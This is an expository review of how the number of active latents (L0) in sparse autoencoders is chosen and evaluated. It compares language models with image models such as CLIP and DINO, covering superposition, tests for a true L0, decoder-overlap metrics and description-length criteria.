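# Does the right level of sparsity for explaining neural networks differ between text, images, audio and video?

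## Background: features, sparse autoencoders and how sparsity is counted

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal numbers. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each internal state of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The researcher has to decide how many entries to use, and the published values for image models are often several times those for language models.

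### Tokens and activations

Most of the networks in question are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then updates each vector in turn, partly with information from the other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked with activations of 512 numbers in the small language model Pythia-70M and 1,024 in the larger Pythia-410M.

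A token is a different unit in each kind of data, so "fifty active entries per token" means different things for different models. In text, a token is a common word or a piece of a rarer one. It can even be part of a letter. In the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Arabic letter often takes up two tokens, and the dictionary had one entry for the first half of the letter and another for the second. An image transformer cuts the picture into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens, and many models add a class token that gathers information about the whole image. In audio models, a token is a short frame of sound, commonly about 20 milliseconds long, so one second of speech makes about fifty tokens. Video models often use patches that also extend through time, such as 16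 by 16 pixels over two successive frames.

### Neurons and superposition

In many layers, each number in the activation is the output of one unit, called a neuron. One way to explain a network is to find out what each neuron responds to, but this works only for some neurons. *Zoom In*, an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, describes neurons that detect curves or dog heads, but also one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. Such neurons make it very hard to explain a network neuron by neuron, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections.

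The leading explanation is superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each feature, a property of the input such as "mentions a dog", as a direction in the space of activations that need not line up with any neuron. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that it has room for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network that uses these can represent far more features than it has neurons. However, the features interfere with one another, so when one is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too.

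How much information is lost when features share space depends on how often they occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features that share a single number. The first feature adds 1 to the number when present, and the second subtracts 1. A positive value then indicates the first feature and a negative value the second. This reading fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, the reading recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance. This is 99% for features present on one input in a hundred, 67% at one in four, and nothing at one in two. Features can therefore share space with little loss only if they are rare, and the small trained networks of Elhage and colleagues follow the same pattern. *Towards a mathematical theory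 of superposition* (2026) summarizes this as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features in total.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two perpendicular feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, so that both neurons respond to both features although the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. The neurons were still polysemantic, because covering several features ambiguously did better on the training objective than covering one exactly and ignoring the rest. Superposition therefore remains a hypothesis for large networks, although the case for SAEs rests mostly on it.

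### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions out of a great many, then one way to find the directions is to look for a dictionary in which every activation has a short description. An SAE learns such a dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation $x$, subtracts a constant vector, multiplies the result by a matrix and adds a second constant, which yields one score for each dictionary entry. An activation rule $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder then multiplies each surviving score by that entry's own direction and adds up the results, together with the first constant, to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

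$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of $f$ are the latents. Older papers also call them features, but a latent may not match anything the network represents, so it helps to have separate words for the two.

Training adjusts the matrices and constants over a large sample of activations. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of them, from a layer of 512 neurons, and learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. The quantity that training lowers is the loss:

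$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty $S$ on descriptions that are not sparse, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. With a dictionary of fixed size, fewer active latents generally mean a worse reconstruction, so reducing one term tends to increase the other. Many designs add a small third term to revive "dead" latents, which have stopped responding to any input.

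The usual score for the reconstruction is explained variance, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on artificial activations, write as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the average activation would score 0. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports 1 minus this score, the fraction of variance unexplained, as a secondary measure. Its main test replaces the original activation with the reconstruction as the language model runs, and measures how much worse the model's predictions get.

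### How each design arrives at its L0

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. A lower L0 means a sparser description, although some authors write "higher sparsity" when they mean a higher L0. The main SAE designs differ in their activation rules and penalties, so they give researchers different amounts of direct control over L0.

The earliest SAEs for language models use a ReLU, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero, and an L1 penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths. L1 stands in for the count of active latents because it has a slope that training can follow and the count does not. But it also penalises latents for being strongly active, so they come out weaker than they should. The researcher chooses the penalty's coefficient, $\lambda$, and finds out the resulting L0 only after training. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues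 (2024) trained three such SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with a coefficient of 5. All three had fewer than 300 latents active on the average token and explained at least 65% of the variance.

JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, gives every latent its own threshold. Scores above the threshold pass unchanged and the rest become zero. The penalty is the number of active latents. A tiny shift in a threshold usually leaves that number unchanged, so they estimate the slope of the average loss from the scores close to the threshold. L0 is still controlled indirectly through $\lambda$, and the $\lambda$ needed to reach a given L0 differs between networks. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted JumpReLU SAEs with L0 near 16, 32 and 64. They used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on the language model GPT-2 Small,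 and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on the larger Gemma 2 2B. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried a more direct method, which penalizes the distance between the actual L0 and a chosen target.

With TopK, the researcher sets the number of active latents directly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep the $k$ largest scores for each token and set the others to zero. They drop the sparsity penalty, so the loss contains only the reconstruction error and a term for dead latents. Every token gets exactly $k$ latents, even if there is little in it to describe.

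BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the $n \times k$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ tokens, so $k$ holds only on average. Bussmann and colleagues found that their SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The cluster at the low end came from the marker that opens each text, whose activation carries little information. After training, one fixed threshold for all latents replaces the selection within the batch, so that a token's description doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. With a fixed threshold, the average can drift away from $k$ on data unlike the training data.

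Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) note in *Sparse but Wrong* that researchers have to choose a target L0 whichever design they use. It is a separate question whether any target is correct, that is, a "true L0" matching the number of features actually active.

### L0, density and the degree of superposition

Papers use "sparse" for at least three different things. L0 is the number of latents active on a token. Feature density is the share of inputs on which a single feature or latent is active. The degree of superposition describes how many features share the available dimensions and how much their directions overlap.

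The first two have an exact relation. Let $p_i$ be the density of latent $i$ in a dictionary of $M$ latents. The number of active latents on a token is a sum of ones and zeros, one for each latent, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}(f_i > 0)\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

This holds even if latents tend to be active together, because averages add regardless of correlation. In one artificial data set in *Sparse but Wrong*, five features are each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 5 × 0.4 = 2.

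The mean density is therefore L0 divided by the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 49,152 latents, an L0 of 50 means a mean density of about 0.1%, so the average latent is active on roughly one token in a thousand. An L0 of 500 means about 1%, or one token in a hundred. Because both percentages are small, a tenfold difference in L0 can look minor in a paper that reports only densities.

Dictionary size matters just as much. Of Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries, the smallest has about 1 million latents and the largest about 34 million, and both have an L0 below 300. At an L0 of 300, the mean density would be 0.03% in the smallest and 0.0009% in the largest. About 65% of the latents in the largest were dead, and leaving them out nearly triples its mean density. L0 also depends on dictionary size. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct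 every activation perfectly with $k = 1$, by holding a separate entry for each, but would explain nothing. An L0 is therefore hard to interpret without the dictionary size and the explained variance.

A mean also hides how unevenly activity is spread across latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. In the SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which had about 131,000 latents and an L0 under 100, fewer than 0.06% of latents were dense. That could be as many as 78 latents, and if each were active on 10% of tokens, together they would account for almost eight of the active latents on an average token.

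Superposition has its own measures. Shi and colleagues count how many features per dimension a given kind of decoder can recover, which can exceed one only if feature directions overlap. *SynthSAEBench* measures the overlap directly, by finding the largest absolute cosine between each feature's direction and any other feature's, then averaging these values over all features. An average of zero means that all the directions are perpendicular to each other.

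The two artificial data sets from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that density, L0 and superposition need not rise and fall together. The small set has five features with a density of 40%, so L0 is 2, and they sit at right angles in a space of 20 dimensions, so there is no superposition. The standard data set of *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an overlap of about 0.15 and an L0 of 34, which makes the mean density 0.2%. Its features are far rarer than those of the small set, yet 17 times as many are active at once. Low density makes superposition practical, but neither density nor L0 measures it.

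### The question

SAEs for image models often have several times as many active latents per token as SAEs for language models, but this doesn't establish that the right number differs between text, images, audio and video. The difference may come from the data, since a patch of an image may contain more separate things than a piece of a word. It may also come from the networks, whose architecture and training may affect how many features are active at once. Or it may come from researchers' choices of $k$ or $\lambda$, dictionary size and the unit over which they count active latents.

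## Tests for a correct number of active features

Asking whether images need more active features than text makes sense only if some values of L0 are better than others. Researchers have tested for a best L0 mainly on language models, in two ways. They look either for the L0 at which an SAE recovers the features that the network itself uses, or for the L0 that gives the shortest description of the activations at a chosen accuracy.

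### L0 as a free choice

Early work on language models treated L0, the average number of active latents, as the researcher's choice. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs with many different sparsity penalties and plotted L0 against the share of variance left unexplained. If activations were sums of a definite number of features, one might expect the curve to bend at that number, because extra latents would help a lot up to that point and little beyond it. They found a smooth curve with no such bend and took this as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is correct, but added that confirming it would take many more experiments.

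Gao and colleagues found a similar relation in GPT-4, where reconstruction error fell smoothly as they raised $k$, as long as $k$ was small compared with the number of dimensions. On this view, a lower L0 gives a simpler but less accurate description, and researchers pick the balance that suits their purpose. They compare two SAE designs by checking which has the lower error at the same L0.

A smooth curve is weak evidence against a true L0, though. Some tokens have more active features than others, and some features contribute far less variance. Both differences would smooth out a bend in the average curve, even if every token had an exact number of active features.

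### The argument for a correct value

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 does have a correct value. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. A network represents each feature as a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. The activation for the word "Canada" might combine directions for "country", "North America", "noun" and "starts with C".
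2. Only a few features are present on any one token. Their average number is the true L0.
3. The purpose of an SAE is to find these directions. Accurate reconstruction is only a means to that end.
4. Training rewards reconstruction, and if the SAE's L0 differs from the true L0, this reward no longer leads to the true directions.

If all four premises hold, an SAE with the wrong L0 has the wrong dictionary, however well it reconstructs activations. The first two premises are assumptions about networks, and the third is about what researchers want. Researchers can test the fourth directly on artificial data, where they choose the features and can compare them with what the SAE learns.

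### When L0 is too low

Their smallest data set has five perpendicular features and a true L0 of 2. One feature, A, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are unrelated to one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. They then started a second SAE from this perfect solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from the solution. The latents for the other four features each took on part of A's direction, so they no longer represented a single feature each.

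When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reversed the correlation, so that A tended to be absent when the others were present, the four latents picked up a negative component of A's direction. Without correlation, there was no mixing. The mixing got worse as L0 fell, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents barely resembled the true features. They expect negative mixing to be a particular problem in language, because most topics rarely occur together. A latent for French poetry, for example, might contain a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

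The larger data set has 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions. The most common feature is about seven times as frequent as the rarest, and the true L0 is 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and the latents for common features were the most wrong.

The SAE with the wrong dictionary nevertheless reconstructed better. An SAE built by hand from the 50 correct directions and allowed an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed latents. Plotting error against L0, the usual way to compare designs, would therefore rank the correct dictionary below the incorrect one.

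A case with two features and one permitted latent shows why. Suppose that the first feature is present alone on 40% of inputs, both features are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the rest. Both have strength 1 when present. A latent that points exactly along the first feature reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses the second feature entirely in the second group, so its average squared error is

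$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$$

Now tilt the latent towards the second feature, so that its direction is 0.6 parts the first and 0.4 parts the second. It makes an error of 0.308 when the first feature is alone, but its error when both are present drops to 0.077:

$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154$$

The tilted latent is never exactly right, but its average error is less than half as large.

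Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the same incentive exists for any number of perpendicular features. Take a latent $i$ that matches its feature exactly, and tilt it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards another feature $j$. Let $\mathcal{A}$ stand for the inputs on which latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present, but the limit on active latents excludes latent $j$. If $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features, the expected error changes at the rate

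$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(\mathcal{A})\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid \mathcal{A}]$$

This is negative whenever such inputs exist, so a small tilt always helps. Training will leave the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

The proof doesn't quite match the experiments. It covers SAEs without the constant vectors that real ones have, and because feature strengths are positive, it predicts positive mixing between any two features that compete in this way. The trained SAEs showed no mixing between uncorrelated features, and negative mixing between features that tended not to occur together. The constant vectors probably explain the difference. They can supply the average contribution of the omitted features, so a latent improves the reconstruction only by predicting departures from that average, which it can do only if the features are correlated.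 The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof of what happens in practice.

### When L0 is too high

With an L0 of 18 on the larger data set, the SAE also mixed features, although many latents were still correct. When an SAE has more active latents than features to describe, it can represent the same activation in many ways. Minimising error then neither identifies the true dictionary nor pushes the SAE towards a wrong one.

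This difference affects whether an SAE can recover from starting at the wrong L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the same data while gradually moving L0 to the correct value of 11. An SAE that started at 20 ended with the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end. Starting too high therefore seems safer than starting too low when the true L0 is uncertain.

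In a real network, too high an L0 can make an SAE learn a different kind of solution. GPT-2 Small has activations of 768 numbers. As $k$ approaches 768, an SAE can reconstruct them well by learning the $k$ directions that explain the most variance and using them on nearly every token. This is much like principal component analysis, a standard method for summarizing data with a few directions. Gao and colleagues checked for such solutions by measuring the average density of the 768 densest latents. Dense solutions began to appear around $k = 256$ and were clear at $k = 512$. At $k = 512$, a larger dictionary also reduced the error much less. Removing a single latent no longer affected just a few of the model's predictions, and the latents were noticeably harder to interpret.

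These results give an upper limit on the number of active features for GPT-2 Small, but not the correct number. The limit presumably depends on the layer's width, since 512 latents is two thirds of the number of dimensions here but would be a much smaller share in a wide layer.

Gao and colleagues also scored the SAEs below this limit, and the best $k$ depended on the score they used. For each of 61 labelled yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a review is positive, they found the single latent that best predicted the answer. These predictions improved and then worsened as $k$ rose, which fits a correct value in between. But simple rules based on the surrounding words explained latents better when $k$ was small. A researcher who wants latents with short explanations would thus choose a lower L0 than one who wants latents that match known properties.

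### Estimating the true L0 from the decoder

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so a practical test has to work from the SAE alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reason that if many latents have absorbed parts of the same features, their directions should overlap. Their measure, $c_{\text{dec}}$, is the average overlap between all pairs of latents in a dictionary of $M$ latents, where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$:

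$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

If the true features are perpendicular, a perfect dictionary has a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of zero. If latents $i$ and $j$ have absorbed amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a common feature, the cosine between them becomes $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. The metric uses the absolute value of the cosine so that negative mixing also counts. Finding the best L0 means training SAEs at different L0 values and looking for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$.

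On the data set with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed close to that value when the features had to fit into 40 dimensions, which forces their directions to overlap. With an SAE of only 25 latents, however, it moved to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common, which a small dictionary should learn first. The correct L0 therefore depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the network. If an image SAE and a text SAE differ in size, a gap between their correct L0s needn't reflect a difference between images and text.

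For real activations, they trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with results on a sparse probing benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on a few latents to predict a labelled property of the text, so an SAE whose latents match such properties should score well.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. At layer 5, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, so the researchers looked at the "elbow", the L0 below which $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises sharply, which was again about 200. For Llama 3.2 1B, the curve had a clear minimum and an elbow also near 200. In each case, sparse probing worked best around the elbow.

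This agreement is the main evidence that the measure works on real networks, since the probing scores come from labelled text and not from the decoder. But it covers only a few layers of two small models, and the best L0 can be read from either the elbow or the lowest point of the curves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider $c_{\text{dec}}$ more reliable for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding an exact optimum.

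A single average L0 may also suit some latents but not others. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing at high L0.

Most SAEs for text are sparser than they should be according to these results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed open SAEs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring them, and found that most had an L0 below 100. Gao and colleagues used $k = 32$ for many of their experiments and an L0 of 128 for some comparisons between designs. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, with an L0 below 300, are at the high end. If about 200 is right for Gemma 2 2B, the gap between text and image SAEs may exist partly because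 researchers have set L0 too low for text.

### What a low overlap can and cannot establish

The recovery argument holds only if the network has sparse features that each correspond to a single direction. Otherwise, there is no true L0 to find. A series of SAEs will still have a lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$, so finding a minimum doesn't show that such features exist. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limit their claims to features of this kind and do not test others.

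Features that vary continuously, such as the angle of a curve, may be an exception. An SAE can cover one with many latents, each responding to a small range of values, and neighbouring latents then have similar directions. This similarity could raise $c_{\text{dec}}$ even when L0 is correct. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that a meaningful fraction of SAE latents for the image classifier InceptionV1 had a near-duplicate.

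The effect is probably small unless such groups are large, because $c_{\text{dec}}$ averages over all pairs. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, giving every latent one exact duplicate would raise the average by only about 0.00003, whereas random directions in 768 dimensions already have an average overlap of about 0.029. Raising the average by 0.0015 would require all the latents to fall into groups of about a hundred, with an average overlap of 0.5 within each group.

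$c_{\text{dec}}$ is also limited because it uses only the decoder. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defends this choice for measuring redundancy, arguing that decoder directions carry the meaning of latents, while encoder directions may be similar only because of the shared pressure to be sparse. But the encoder determines when a latent is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE can have a decoder direction that is exactly right even though the matching latent is almost never in the top $k$. A dictionary can therefore look correct while the SAE describes individual tokens incorrectly.

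*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proposes a weaker test that doesn't require knowledge of the true features. The same SAE is trained more than once, and the runs are compared on both their dictionaries and which latents are active for each input. Both comparisons are necessary because, as the paper proves, for some dictionaries two equally accurate SAEs can share the dictionary and still activate different latents on the same input. If the runs disagree, at least one has failed to find the network's own features, though agreement doesn't prove that any run has found them. In any modality, repeating the test at several values of L0 could show which values give the most stable SAEs.

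### Description length

The second approach to choosing L0 uses description length and doesn't assume that a network has true features. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each token, the sender states which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver reconstructs the activation. The description length is the number of bits in the sender's message. Among SAEs whose error is below a chosen tolerance, the best is the one with the shortest description length.

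They give an approximate upper bound on the description length for a dictionary of $D$ latents:

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Here $B$ is the number of bits used for each latent's strength, and $\log_2 D$ is the number needed to identify one latent. A higher L0 means more latents to identify. Lowering L0 without losing accuracy usually requires a larger dictionary, so identifying each latent takes more bits. The description therefore tends to be shortest at an intermediate L0, whereas reconstruction error keeps falling as L0 rises.

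Their example is an SAE for GPT-2 Small with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. With 7 bits per strength, a token takes about 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the activation's 768 numbers directly at the same precision. At the other extreme, an SAE could have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens and activate only one at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this, but their formula gives about 2,006 (7 for the strength and 1,999 to identify the latent). The ordinary SAE still gives the shortest description of the three, but the comparison is somewhat biased towards it because it leaves out 7% of the variance, while the other two lose nothing.

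The formula overstates the cost of naming latents, because it also pays for their order, which carries no information. The exact cost of naming $k$ active latents is the logarithm of the number of possible sets:

$$\log_2 \binom{D}{k}$$

In a dictionary of 49,152 latents, specifying which 50 are active takes about 565 bits, and specifying which 500 are active takes about 4,020. The approximate formula would give 779 and 7,792. Specifying ten times as many latents takes only about seven times as many bits, because the average per latent falls from about 11 bits at $k = 50$ to about 8 at $k = 500$.

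Recording the strength of each active latent adds 7 bits per latent, which brings the total to about 915 bits for 50 active latents and 7,520 for 500. In a layer of 768 dimensions, the description with 500 latents is longer than the activation itself at the same precision. The two are equally long at about 345 active latents. A longer description would not compress the activation, but it might still be useful if people could understand the latents more easily than the original numbers.

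These totals don't show that 50 is better than 500, because 500 latents would normally reconstruct the activation more accurately. To compare fairly, Ayonrinde and colleagues fix the tolerance and train SAEs of different sizes and L0 that all meet it. They then round the strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, calculate each SAE's description length and choose the SAE with the shortest.

They tried this on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The SAEs they compared all had about the same error. Those with a large dictionary and a low L0 learned latents that resembled whole digits from the training data, while those with a small dictionary and a high L0 learned small fragments. The shortest descriptions came from an SAE in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that could be part of several digits. The result is encouraging, but the images are simple and the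 SAEs described their pixels, not the activations of a network.

A higher L0 can also give a shorter description when the lower L0 comes from splitting features unnecessarily. Suppose that two properties are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An SAE with one latent for each has an L0 of 0.20. Adding a third latent that replaces the other two when both properties are present lowers L0 to 0.19. But the number of bits needed to state which latents are active rises from 0.938 to 0.954 per input, so the SAE is better without the third latent. If the properties nearly always occur together, with both present on 9% of inputs, the third latent lowers the number of bits to about 0.60, so the SAE is better with it.

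### The choice of accuracy

Comparing SAEs by description length requires a tolerance for reconstruction error, which the method doesn't supply. A stricter tolerance requires more active latents or a larger dictionary, so two researchers with different tolerances can arrive at different values of L0 for the same network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also object that the method can't be used to choose L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because the SAEs being compared must reconstruct about equally well. At a fixed size, a higher L0 normally lowers the error, so perhaps only one value of L0 matches the required accuracy. Researchers using the method choose dictionary size and L0 together.

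*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for equal reconstruction by including the bits needed to describe whatever the SAE leaves out. It adds the exact number of bits needed to identify the active parts of the dictionary, the bits for their strengths, the bits for correcting the remaining error to the chosen accuracy, and a share of the bits for the dictionary itself. A sparse description with a large error can then be compared fairly with a denser, more accurate one. In principle, the same total can be used to compare different values of L0 at the same dictionary size.

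They also have a way of choosing the accuracy. They took activations from DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, and rounded them more and more coarsely until performance on other tasks began to fall. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected as long as the rounded activations kept about 80% of the variance. Depth estimation required about 90% to retain 95% of its accuracy. Because this tolerance is based on how useful the activations are for a particular task, the same image model could have a higher correct L0 for someone studying depth than for someone studying classification.

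### Use on image and audio models

No one appears to have used either test to set L0 for an image model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested $c_{\text{dec}}$ only on language models, although they recommend it for models in fields without labelled benchmarks, such as biology or chemistry. Fel and colleagues applied description length to DINOv3 to decide how many dimensions a concept should have, but they fixed the number of active concepts in advance at 8, 16, 32 or 64. It is less certain whether anyone has used either test to set L0 for an audio model.

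Researchers working on images have used other criteria. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes choosing the sparsity penalty by reconstruction error on held-out images. Since error generally falls as more latents become active, this rule tends to favour a high L0. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a sparsity penalty to TopK SAEs and considers only settings that reconstruct at least as well as an SAE without the penalty. Among these, it chooses the penalty's strength by a monosemanticity score, which rewards latents that respond to one kind of thing. These two rules could lead to different values of L0 even for the same image model.

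## Images compared with text: the measured gap and the unit of counting

### The direct comparison

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) directly compares an image model, CLIP ViT-B/32, with a language model, GPT-2 Small. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. ViT-B/32 is the image network. It cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, adds a class token, and passes the 50 tokens through twelve layers. Each activation has 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 Small.

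They trained SAEs on all twelve layers, using a ReLU with an L1 penalty and a dictionary of 49,152 latents. Training took one pass through ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. For GPT-2, they took L0 values from SAEs that Joseph Bloom had published in 2024. Image patches had 300 to 700 active latents, while GPT-2's tokens had 20 to 50.

The paper reports a gap of 3 to 14 times, but its own ranges of 20 to 50 and 300 to 700 suggest a gap of 6 to 35 times. Even a threefold gap would matter to someone choosing $k$ for an image model.

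L0 also varied within the image model, where patches near the centre of the picture had more active latents than patches near the edge at every layer up to the last. Joseph and colleagues suggest that central patches contain more information, which is plausible because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Since the network and the SAE are the same for every patch at a given layer, this variation is better evidence than the GPT-2 comparison that L0 responds to content. However, separating the effect of content from that of position would require pictures with the subject off to one side.

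Unlike the patches, the class token had few active latents in the early layers, about as few as a GPT-2 token, and many more from around layers 6 and 7. One likely reason is that the class token starts as the same vector for every image, so at first there is little to describe. By the last layer it has to summarize the whole image. In GPT-2, the number of active latents per token stayed fairly constant across layers.

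### Accuracy, dictionary size and penalty

The CLIP and GPT-2 sides of this comparison have the same number of dimensions but little else in common. Their training data necessarily differ. The paper doesn't report explained variance, dictionary size or penalty for the GPT-2 SAEs, so the CLIP SAEs may have more active latents because images need them, or only because the CLIP SAEs describe activations more accurately.

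A second paper by the same group lets us check the image side of the comparison. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) released a software toolkit and more than 80 trained SAEs and related models. These cover CLIP ViT-B/32 and DINO, an image model that learns without labels or captions. The CLIP SAEs have the same dictionary size and training images as those in the comparison with GPT-2. The table gives L0 and explained variance for SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer updates. Layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

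| Network and SAE design | Tokens covered | L0 across layers | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ReLU | Patches and class token | 718–2,068 | 91–99% |
| CLIP, ReLU | Patches only, all layers but 10 | 758–1,008 | 99% |
| CLIP, ReLU | Patches only, layer 10 | 89 | 72% |
| CLIP, ReLU | Class token only | 314–935 | 65–96% |
| CLIP, TopK | Class token only | 64 | 84–96% |
| DINO, ReLU | Patches and class token | 507–1,105 | 90–99% |

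*Prisma* reports that its image SAEs have an L0 of about 500 or more and explained variance comparable to that of language SAEs. Its tables suggest that the image SAEs explain more variance than language SAEs do. Most of those covering patches explain 98% or 99% of the variance, whereas the GPT-2 Small SAE that Ayonrinde and colleagues used as their example explained 93% with an L0 of 65. Those image SAEs therefore leave 1% or 2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 7% for the GPT-2 Small SAE.

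Explaining these last few percentage points of variance takes many more active latents. At layer 2 of CLIP, the SAE for all tokens had a penalty five times as strong as at the neighbouring layers. It explained 91% of the variance with 718 active latents, while the SAEs at layers 1 and 3 explained 98% with 1,508 and 2,054. The patches-only SAE at layer 10 had a far stronger penalty than the others, and its L0 was 89, against 855 at layer 9 and 829 at layer 11. Adjacent layers of a network usually hold similar activations, so the penalty probably accounts for most of these differences. Similarly, the SAE at layer 8 of DINO explained 90% with about half as many active latents as the SAEs at the neighbouring layers, which explained 98% or 99%.

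Many of the L0 values in the table are too high to be a count of features. A CLIP activation has 768 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any sum of latents with positive strengths in 768 dimensions can be rewritten as a sum of at most 768 of those latents, so an SAE with 2,068 active latents uses at least 1,300 more than its reconstruction requires. Nearly all the ReLU SAEs in the table also have an L0 above about 345, where the description becomes longer than the activation itself. Most are above 512, where dense solutions were already clear in GPT-2 Small.

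The class token allows a cleaner comparison of SAE designs, because Joseph and colleagues trained both a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE on it at every layer. The ReLU SAEs had between 5 and 15 times as many active latents, but the TopK SAEs explained at least as much variance at ten of the twelve layers and one percentage point less at the other two. At layer 11, the ReLU SAE explained 65% of the variance with 386 active latents, while the TopK SAE explained 84% with 64.

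Some of the ReLU SAEs were not sparse in any useful sense. At layer 2, only about 1,250 of the 49,152 latents were ever active on a class token, and the average image activated 712 of them. A typical latent in this group was therefore active on more than half of all images.

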